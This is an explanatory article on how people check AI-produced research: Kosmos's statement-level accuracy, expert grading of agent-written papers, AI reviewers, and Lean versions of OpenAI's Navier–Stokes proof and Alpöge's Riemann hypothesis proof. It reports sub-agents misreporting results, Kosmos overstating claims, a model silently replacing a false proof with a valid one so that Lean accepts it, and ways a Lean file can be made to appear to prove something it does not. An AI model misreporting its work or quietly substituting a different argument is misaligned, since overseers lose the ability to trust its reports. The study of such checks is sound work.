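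Every statement in the final report links to a paper or to a notebook, a file that holds code and its results. The links make checking easier because readers can see where each statement came from, but rerunning a notebook that contains a mistake will give the same wrong number.

Even tracing numbers to their origin is hard to automate. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, built a program that does this for papers written by other AI agents. Human annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 claims it certified were traceable. The program could verify only some of the claims in a paper, and a traceable number can still be wrong.

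Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a person would need about four months to do the reading and analysis in one run, assuming 15 minutes per paper and two hours per notebook. Repeating whole runs would be impractical, so they checked a sample.

### How scientists judged 102 statements

The team took 102 statements from three reports that it considered representative. The instructions to evaluators describe the statements as a random sample. Evaluators received the report and the dataset, but not the code or papers behind each statement.

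The standard for accuracy depended on the type of statement. For a statement based on data analysis, evaluators ran their own analysis and accepted the statement if its central idea held, even if the numbers differed slightly. For a statement about the literature, they looked for support in published papers. They rejected it if any part was obviously wrong, but could accept it if some parts had support and others were unclear. For an interpretation, they assumed the surrounding context was correct and judged only whether the statement was a reasonable inference from it.

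| Type of statement | Accepted | Share | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74 to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64 to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36 to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71 to 86% |

The paper gives only the percentages and the total of 102 statements. The other counts are inferred from those figures, and the intervals are calculated from the counts. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat the statements as independent, although many statements in a report rely on the same analysis.

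Withholding the code was a good decision because it stopped evaluators from repeating Kosmos's mistakes. In one case, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in mice kept warm. The evaluator found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance, and suspected that Kosmos had mixed up some of the mice's values.

However, the evaluators used the same data as Kosmos, so this wasn't an independent test. If each of the 166 analyses in a run tested for a pattern that doesn't exist, about eight would detect one by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. An evaluator who repeated one of those eight on the same data would get the same result and accept the statement. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside evaluation of Kosmos in radiation biology, recommends testing Kosmos's results against suitable null models, which show what the same analysis produces when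 no real pattern exists.

Some details of the procedure may also have raised the score. If an evaluator answered "unsure" and the statement was badly worded or incomplete, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. Ordinary readers don't get this clarification, and the paper doesn't report how many statements needed it. The abstract calls the evaluators independent, but the paper credits ten of its own authors, one of them at Edison, with "scientific evaluation of Kosmos output". The paper doesn't say whether these ten judged any of the 102 statements.

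Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* says 79.4 per cent of the system's "conclusions" are accurate, but the study measured statements, most of which were steps toward a conclusion. The figure may also be out of date, because Edison Scientific now refers to an earlier design as "Legacy Kosmos" and says its agents write their own code instead of using specially built tools. The company has since announced that the drug maker Pfizer will use Kosmos across its research and development.

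### Why interpretations did worst

Interpretations scored lowest, at 58 per cent, even though evaluators assumed their context was correct. The other two types combined scored 84 per cent. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably not just luck.

One rejected interpretation concerned fats in the brains of cooled mice. Polyunsaturated fats help cell membranes stay fluid in the cold. Kosmos found that they made up 31.0 per cent of one class of membrane fat in cooled mice and 30.0 per cent in mice that had received the same brain stimulation but stayed warm, a statistically significant difference. Kosmos concluded that the cooled mice's membranes had changed composition to adapt to the cold.

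The evaluator pointed out that untreated mice, at 30.6 per cent, fell between the two groups and didn't differ significantly from either. If cooling caused the shift, the cooled mice should also have more of these fats than the untreated ones, although groups of six mice are too small to detect a slight difference reliably. The report also didn't show that a shift of one percentage point is enough to protect a membrane. Its interpretation is therefore unsupported, even if all the numbers are right.

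Mitchener and colleagues think that interpretations did badly because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. A run on diabetes is probably another example. Kosmos searched several databases for proteins that might control a group of five genes. It found one significant match (p = 0.042), a protein that regulated only two of the five. The paper mentions no correction for the number of searches, so the match may be due to chance. Kosmos still used it to explain how a gene variant protects against diabetes.

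Another, more general reason is that the output of a calculation limits how Kosmos can report it, whereas many interpretations fit the same output. The evaluators also noted that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims. Some of the gap may come from the evaluators, since scientists can disagree about what counts as a reasonable inference. Mitchener and colleagues don't report how often two evaluators would have agreed.

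### How errors add up

Suppose a conclusion needs ten statements to be true, each has a 79.4 per cent chance of being true, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten are true is 0.794 to the tenth power, or about 10 per cent. With twenty statements, it is about 1 per cent. A 90 per cent chance that all ten are true would require each to be about 99 per cent reliable.

This calculation is often too pessimistic, because statements that share a source tend to be right or wrong together. The 25 claims behind a typical Kosmos discovery come from only eight or nine agent tasks. If ten statements came from four notebooks, and the statements from each notebook were either all true or all false, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.794 to the fourth power, or 40 per cent. If they all came from one notebook, it would be 79.4 per cent. The average number of false statements is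 the same in each case, but the errors bunch together.

The calculation is also wrong when statements support a conclusion separately. If any one of three independent lines of evidence would be enough, and each has a 79.4 per cent chance of holding, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one holds. That figure no longer applies if all three rely on the same flawed dataset.

Many statements in a report aren't needed for its conclusion. On average, about five of 25 claims would be false, but if the conclusion depends on only three of the 25, the chance that all three are true is about 50 per cent. A reader with limited time would do better to check the statements the conclusion depends on than to check a random sample. Even if one of those statements is false, the conclusion may still be true for some other reason, so the 50 per cent figure is the chance that all three statements are true,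 not the chance that the conclusion is true.

Multiplying is appropriate for interpretations, though, because the evaluators judged them assuming their context was correct. If an interpretation rests on two independent data analyses, the chance that both analyses are right and the inference from them is reasonable is 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579, or about 42 per cent. That is probably a better guide to a typical conclusion than 79.4 per cent.

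### What checking the parts can miss

Evaluators can judge only the statements that a report contains. Each discovery draws on eight or nine tasks, so a report with four discoveries uses at most 36 of the roughly 200 tasks in a run. The other tasks may be irrelevant, or they may include an analysis that contradicts the report's conclusion. If Kosmos left that analysis out, every statement in the report could still pass evaluation.

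*FIRE-Bench* (2026) measures such omissions by giving agents questions already answered in published papers. An AI model splits both the agent's conclusion and the published findings into small claims and compares them. *Precision* is the share of the agent's claims that match the published findings, and *recall* is the share of the published findings that the agent rediscovered. An agent that reports two of five published findings and nothing else has 100 per cent precision and 40 per cent recall.

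The 79.4 per cent figure for Kosmos is similar to precision, but there is no matching figure for recall. Measuring recall requires a list of what the report should have contained, and nobody has that list for a new question. The published findings are also an imperfect standard, because the benchmark counts a correct discovery as an error if the original researchers missed it.

Checking statements also doesn't show whether Kosmos chose a good question. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't measure whether Kosmos ran the analyses most likely to yield something new or interesting. They add that Kosmos often invents its own measures, which may be statistically sound but hard to understand. An evaluator can reproduce the value of such a measure exactly without learning whether it was worth calculating.

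Finally, the statements supporting a conclusion may all be true without implying it. One of Kosmos's reported discoveries concerns neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's damage begins early. In ageing mice, these neurons showed less activity in ten genes for *flippases*, which keep a certain lipid on the inner side of the cell membrane. When the lipid appears on the outside, it prompts microglia, the brain's immune cells, to eat the cell. Kosmos also found that microglia's genes for eating cells became more active, and proposed that microglia remove the neurons because the neurons lose their flippases.

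The team found the same changes, but smaller, in another laboratory's mouse data, and a similar trend in human brain tissue. These findings independently test the claims about gene activity, but none of the data show that the lipid reached the outside of the neurons or that microglia ate the neurons. Mitchener and colleagues nevertheless write that the discovery "establishes a novel mechanism".

In Hardwig's chain of experts, someone had to know that the premises together implied the conclusion. Checking a report one statement at a time also requires such a person, and a missing step in the argument can be hard to spot even without a dishonest debater trying to hide it.

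### Agents' papers graded by people who had studied the same question

Someone who has spent months on the same problem may be best placed to notice a missing step or a poor choice of question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on machine learning. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

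This has advantages over submitting the papers to a conference. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. And because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the graders found their initial ideas reasonable. But the agents then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon.

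One question was how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. The agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and argued that no such signal could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example. Even if every negative result were correct, another signal might work. A reviewer who checked only the individual results would have missed the paper's main fault.

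Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code rather than scoring individual statements. They found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make the papers look better. Sub-agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. The failures therefore seem to have come mostly from poor choices and reasoning rather than false reporting.

A second trial of the same question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems, although that agent found a dataset with real changes in it. The evidence is limited to two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Several of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway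 pace. They have released the reviews and most of the logs so that others can judge, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

### When the reviewers are AI models too

The agents in that study could ask AI reviewers for criticism before submitting. The reviewer built into their setup never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same faults as the human graders. It noted that six failed measures didn't prove that nothing would work. But it listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. A list of separate objections, like a list of separate statements, doesn't show which ones matter to the conclusion.

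Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether this reviewer recognises good research, because it reviewed only bad papers and might reject everything. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the human experts later rejected. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its AI system's papers score higher than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences, but the scores come from the same Stanford tool and one other AI reviewer. Given Kirgis and colleagues' experience, these scores are weak evidence that experts would accept the papers.

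Agreement between AI reviewers doesn't establish that their scores are accurate. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) had three language models score 75 papers by five AI systems. Even the best system averaged less than 2.5 out of 5. Scores from Gemini and Claude had a correlation of 0.91, which the paper treats as evidence that they are reliable. The two models could also agree because their errors are correlated, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without scores from human experts.

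In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models reviewed five papers for which an agent had also chosen the research question. They gave average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Such questions are easier to answer correctly, so a high correctness score may partly reflect how little the study could have discovered.

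## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its computer-checked version

Two AI reviewers may agree about a paper because they share the same mistakes. Mathematics allows a stricter check, because people can rewrite a proof as code and have a program test every step. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with a version written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

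The Lean version is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but much weaker evidence that the 166-page proof is correct, because in places the code proves a different statement by a different argument.

### From a fluid at rest to unbounded speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as continuous. In 1934, Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a *blowup*, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, works against blowup by evening out differences in speed. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

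The official problem has four versions, and solving any one is enough. Versions A and B require a proof that flows stay smooth when no outside force acts. Versions C and D require an example of breakdown and allow a smooth outside force. In A and C the fluid fills infinite space, while in B and D its motion repeats at regular intervals in space.

OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its system established C and D. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) gives the exact theorem. For every viscosity, there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region of space and time, that sets a resting fluid in motion. The flow stays smooth before time 1 and its kinetic energy stays bounded, but its top speed grows without bound as time approaches 1.

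The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. Its energy can stay finite because the fast region shrinks. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so if the speed in that region rises tenfold while the volume falls a thousandfold, the region's energy drops to a tenth.

Finding a flow that blows up is easy if the force can be anything. A mathematician could write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite at time 1 and define the force as whatever makes the equations hold, but that force would normally become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow whose enormous acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

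*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains how the proof begins with an approximate flow that keeps roughly the same shape as it shrinks. This leaves an error that a smooth force can't absorb. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) describes how the proof cancels this error by adding small, rapid pulses to the flow. The pulses' motion averages out, but they have a lasting effect on momentum because the flow of momentum depends on products of velocities. For example, the square of a velocity that alternates between +1 and −1 averages 1, even though the velocity itself averages zero. Further corrections then remove the remaining error.

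OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, using an unreleased model. It had some groups of agents try to prove that flows stay smooth and others try to disprove it. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents and moved more resources to them. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has released, then took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. All these figures come from OpenAI.

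Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admits. OpenAI denies having seen their work before its release but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

### Writing a theorem for a computer

*Formalisation* means rewriting a mathematical statement or proof in a language that lets a computer check every step. For example, one could formalise the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

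The author first defines every object in the theorem. Lean's library already contains the real numbers and their arithmetic, so only p needs a new definition here. The Navier–Stokes theorem also requires definitions of a smooth force, a solution and finite energy.

Next, the author writes the statement that for every real number x, if −1 ≤ x, then 0 ≤ p(x), followed by its proof. One proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square can't be negative, and x + 1 can't be negative when x is at least −1, so their product can't be negative. A textbook might leave some of this to the reader, but Lean requires a reason for each step. Authors can use *tactics*, small programs that fill in routine steps.

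Lean's *kernel*, a relatively small program, then checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. It applies the same rules whether a student or 10,000 agents wrote the proof. If a tactic or an AI model makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the proof, so readers need to trust the kernel but not the author.

Formalising proofs used to be very slow. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. He supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's paper. OpenAI reports 17 hours, nearly 8,000 times fewer, but this is elapsed time and doesn't account for the cost of computing. A commenter on Cook's blog guesses that the computing cost one or two million dollars, about the same as 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. If so,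 OpenAI's formalisation would have cost about a thirteenth as much as doing the work by hand.

### What the checker leaves to people

The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from certain assumptions. People still have to check that the assumptions are acceptable and that the statement means what they intended. In a February 2026 post, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that Lean can provide "extremely high confidence" in a proof, but he listed ways a Lean certificate can be unsatisfactory or even worthless if an AI model wrote it without expert supervision.

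One is an extra *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms. If an author added the Navier–Stokes theorem itself as a fourth, the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it. This is easy to detect because a Lean command lists every axiom a proof depends on. The same command also exposes "sorry", the placeholder that lets an author skip a proof. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a separate formalisation of the older theory of generalised solutions, uses this command to show that its theorems need only the standard three.

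Tao also warns of malicious *metaprogramming*, meaning code that manipulates other code while Lean processes a file. An author could use it to make a file appear to prove something it doesn't. It is sensible to recheck the finished proof with a separate program, outside the author's file.

The remaining danger on Tao's list is a subtle error in the formal statement that lets an author prove the theorem on a technicality. He considers this a particular risk when an AI model wrote the statement as well as the proof. In the Navier–Stokes case, suppose the definition of a smooth force required smoothness only before time 1. The easy construction described earlier would then satisfy the formal statement, and the kernel would accept the proof even though it didn't solve the Millennium Prize Problem.

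Such errors do occur. In a forum thread by Wieser, Vergo and Skrivan (2026), Skrivan recalls that an earlier Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem was mostly AI-generated and had "lots of issues". *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements, includes tests for such errors. Some confirm that a definition agrees with the standard one in Lean's library. Others are short proofs that show what is wrong with a statement and should stop working once someone corrects the statement.

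The theorem for infinite space in OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, is roughly that for every viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. This matches version C in substance, but a reviewer must also read the definitions behind words such as "smooth". A specialist in fluid equations who knows Lean can manage this, because the amount of reading depends on the statement, not on the length of the proof.

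According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seem to agree that the proof is correct. The fact that the code compiles doesn't settle whether it proves the right statement. University of Cambridge mathematician Anders Hansen's opinion is more useful on that point, because he has studied the code closely and criticised how OpenAI's paper relates to it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that he nevertheless thinks the code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

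### A false proof that became a valid one

Hansen's criticism concerns the proof in the paper. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people call automatic formalisation. The first is to produce any valid Lean proof of a theorem, using a written proof as a guide. The second is to translate the written proof faithfully, so that each step in the code corresponds to a step in the text. Only success at the second would show that the written proof is correct.

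To illustrate the difference, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the small theorem about p(x) and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The false proof claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are non-negative when x is at least −1. Both claims are wrong. At x = 0, p(x) is 1 but the product is −1, and the factor x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and used that instead.

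Lean correctly accepted the result. A reader told only that the model had formalised the proof and that Lean had accepted it might well conclude that the original argument was sound.

The usual procedure encourages such repairs. An AI model drafts code, Lean reports errors, and the model revises the code until Lean accepts it. No step compares the code with the written proof. If that proof contains a mistake, Lean will reject a faithful translation, so the model can succeed only by departing from the text. The procedure is useful for finding out whether a theorem is true, but it hides the errors that a referee of the written proof would want to find.

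### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns the equation Nφ = F, where N measures how fast a function changes in a fixed direction on a *torus*, a square whose opposite edges are joined. The function F is known and has an average of zero, and φ is the solution with the same average. The lemma limits how large φ and its derivatives can be, given the size of F and its derivatives. Writing ‖G‖ₘ for the largest value reached by a function G or any of its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are:

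Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version needs one more derivative of F to control the same derivatives of φ, so it is weaker. If F is a ripple of height 1 and each derivative is ten times as large as the one before, then for m = 0 the paper's bound is 10,000 times a constant and the Lean bound is 100,000 times a constant.

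The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. In both, F is a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, with larger |k| for finer waves. Solving for φ can magnify a wave by a factor of up to about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so each term in the final sum is at most about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, each size has roughly |k| waves, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/|k|² over the sizes, which is finite. The Lean proof uses the extra derivative to get terms of about 1/|k|⁴, which also have a finite sum.

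The paper's argument for this lemma is therefore sound as far as this calculation goes, and the stronger bound is very probably true. But a reader has to work through the mathematics to conclude this, because the code OpenAI cites doesn't prove the stronger bound. The weaker bound was evidently enough for the rest of the Lean proof.

A second, larger mismatch is in the proof that two flows with the same start and force must be identical. This proof is needed to show that no smooth solution exists, because a force that produces one flow that blows up could still allow another that stays smooth. Equation (10.19) limits the effect of the pressure on the difference between the two flows. The paper's limit depends only on the size of that difference within a region, while the limit in the Lean code also depends on how steeply the difference varies. Neither version follows easily from the other.

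The arguments differ too. The paper cites a published theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about the same operators and compensates by using an extra derivative. GPT-6 Astra may have chosen this route because it was easier to formalise, which is often a good reason to change a proof. But the change means Lean hasn't checked the paper's argument.

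Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They used GPT-6 Astra to help look for discrepancies. When they told it to examine Lemma 8.6, it described the discrepancy there in less than four minutes, but confirming this took careful work by hand. Two examples can't show how much of the paper differs from the code.

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. This is plausible, and two sound proofs would support the theorem better than one. But it would also mean that Lean has checked only the proof that isn't in the paper.

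### How hard faithful translation can be

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always translate mathematics faithfully. Their example is a textbook that gives an equation containing a number n and several unknowns. The author defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if such an n exists.

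Suppose the equation is x + y = n. It always has the solution x = n and y = 0, so no n fits the definition and r doesn't exist. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the result even though no n or r fits the author's sentence.

A perfectly reliable translator would have to detect this, but no program can do so for every equation with nine or more unknowns. The task is a harder version of Hilbert's tenth problem, whose solution showed that no program can tell whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Here the program must decide whether some n leaves the equation without a solution. It would fail for some equations even with an imaginary device that solves the *halting problem*, which is to tell whether any given program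 will eventually stop.

The paper measures such difficulty by how many *limits* a problem needs. The halting problem needs one. A program can be run with the answer "no" until it stops, when the answer switches to "yes". The answer is eventually right, but an observer who sees "no" never knows whether it is final. Bastounis and colleagues construct problems that need two limits, three limits, and so on by adding layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of n. No finite number of limits would be enough for a translator that handled all of these problems. This is what they mean when they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

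The result rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is right about every possible text, but not one that handles most real papers and sometimes answers "I can't tell". It also doesn't show that any particular paper is impossible to translate. Similarly, no program can decide the truth of every statement in arithmetic, but mathematicians still prove theorems. A translator could also add the condition "if such an n exists" and leave the reader to check whether one does, although that would change the claim if its author had assumed that n exists.

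The theorem also doesn't explain what went wrong in OpenAI's case. A bound with m + 4 derivatives is unambiguous, and a translator could have preserved it in Lean. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI's process rewarded code that compiled.

### Comparing the text and the code step by step

Even if nobody can guarantee that a whole paper has been translated faithfully, people can still compare individual steps. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Lean to find the first error in a written proof. The system breaks the proof into smaller parts and checks whether each formal statement means the same as the written one.

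A proof may go from a to b and then from b to c. If an AI model proves in Lean that a implies c, it hasn't checked either step. FaithSieve therefore breaks the proof into small transitions, each with its current assumptions and goal. A language model rates how suspicious each transition looks, and the system focuses on the earliest suspicious one and a few before it, because running Lean on every transition would take too many resources.

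For each selected transition, the system writes down what has to be true and translates that into Lean. An automated judge then scores the translation between 0 and 1:

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall match

If the translation keeps three of four premises and the whole conclusion, and gets 0.9 for overall match, its score is √0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.78. If it replaces the conclusion with an unrelated one, the score is 0, however well the premises match. When the score is too low, the system revises the translation before it relies on anything Lean proves.

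This kind of check would treat the claim p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² as a separate step in the false proof about p(x). Lean could refute the claim by setting x to 0, and no later step could repair it. Comparing statements should also reveal the fifth derivative in Lemma 8.6.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the system could recognise a correct proof or identify the first wrong step. On proofs for 350 olympiad problems, it succeeded 81.4 per cent of the time, while the same language model scored 72.3 per cent when it judged the proofs directly. On 200 university problems, the figures were 84.5 and 75.0 per cent. The system still got about one in six of the university proofs wrong, and those proofs were far shorter than 166 pages.

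AI models also split the proof and judge the translations, so they may miss a change of meaning that another model introduced. Bastounis and colleagues describe a case where this seems to have happened. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI models had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Lean users soon found serious faults. One user said that no statement from one book was accurately formalised, although Meta's paper put the share at 56 per cent.

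*Unit* (Coquand, 2026) takes a different approach, without an AI judge. Unit is a proof checker that reports which definitions it had to open, or expand into their full meaning, to check each step. A reader can compare this list with the written proof. If the text says that a step follows from the definition of a prime number, the checker should open that definition. If it also opens twenty others, the code may use a different argument.

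Coquand acknowledges that Unit's report can mislead. An unexpected definition may reflect only how the code represents an object, and even a perfect match can't rule out a different argument or a wrong statement. Unit checks proofs written in its own language, so it can't simply be run on OpenAI's Lean code. Its report is useful mainly for helping a human reviewer decide where to look.

### Understanding a proof that people already believe

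Mathematicians usually read a proof to find out whether a theorem is true and to learn why. The Lean check largely establishes that OpenAI's theorem is true, but it barely helps them understand why. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR in September that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Gómez-Serrano said the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He said that for now it "doesn't teach us much", but he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

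This matters because the million-dollar question was partly a means to an end. Buckmaster hoped solving it would produce new tools for understanding complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence. Knowing only that blowup is possible doesn't provide those tools. In his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao explains that people rarely had to state such goals, because anyone who solved a hard problem would naturally record the difficulties, cite earlier work and learn from failed attempts. An AI model can achieve the stated goal without doing any of this.

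*Proof digestion* is the work of turning a correct but obscure proof into one that people can follow and use. In an early example, Lei and Ren wrote two papers solely to make OpenAI's argument readable. They claim no original mathematics, but they add a new simplified model to explain the core of the vortex.

Such a rewrite gives some independent evidence about the written proof, because two specialists had to follow the argument closely enough to explain it. But it has the same weakness as a Lean translation. Mathematicians may repair a gap while rewriting, perhaps without noticing, so a sound rewrite doesn't establish that the original was sound. This hardly matters to most readers, who would rather have a clear, correct proof than know whether an unclear one contains a mistake.

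Lei and Ren completed their account in November. By December 2026, the theorem had a Lean proof, broad acceptance among mathematicians and a full explanation written by people. Whether OpenAI's paper matched its code was still in doubt. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The theorem covers only flows with an outside force, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November.

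Other mathematicians are already building on OpenAI's work, and how much the mismatch matters to them depends on which parts they use. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, insert scaled copies of the blowup solution into other flows. They rely on the properties listed in the main theorem, such as the solution being confined to a bounded region, but not on how the paper arrives at the solution. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) describes how the flow behaves near the singular point, citing individual equations and part of a proof from OpenAI's paper. Anyone who relies on details like these should compare them with the corresponding Lean statements or check the written argument by hand.

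## The Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills proofs: a machine certificate and a committee

Readers of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had a paper and a Lean version, but it was unclear whether the two matched. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean code, which he had produced with Claude. Apart from a four-page note, there is no written proof for people to read. In October, OpenAI had announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The company gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it.

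The evidence that Alpöge's theorem is true is now very strong, and outsiders have confirmed that the code states the Riemann hypothesis correctly. The Yang–Mills committee also eventually relied on Lean to check the steps of the proof, but critics dispute whether the theorem is the one the prize problem requires.

### What Alpöge says he doesn't understand

The zeta function, ζ(s), is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is a complex number whose real part is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of one half. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given value differs from the usual estimate. Computers had already checked trillions of zeros without finding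 an exception, but infinitely many zeros remain.

Alpöge began working on the problem in earnest on 6 October and made the crucial breakthrough on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Hindustan Times (2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. In a footnote, Alpöge concedes that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

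The work also produced more than 250,000 pages of text, which Alpöge hasn't released. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Brian Conrad of Stanford University called this "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, arguing that Alpöge had found a proof but hadn't claimed to have written it in the traditional sense.

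Hardwig argued that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Here even the author defers to the machine on parts of his own proof. But anyone with a powerful enough computer can test the code. One of the checking programs, con-leche, took three and a quarter minutes, while a person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days.

### Four questions and who answered them

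On 12 November, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies them to Alpöge's proof. Because the questions came out before the proof, nobody could have adjusted them to suit it.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered all four on 21 November. Mathlib is the shared mathematics library that Lean users maintain.

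| Question | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement correct? | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the statement in Mathlib | It is the Riemann hypothesis |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors, and the same raw proof file each time |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement | An exact match |
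| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers tested the raw proof | All accepted it |

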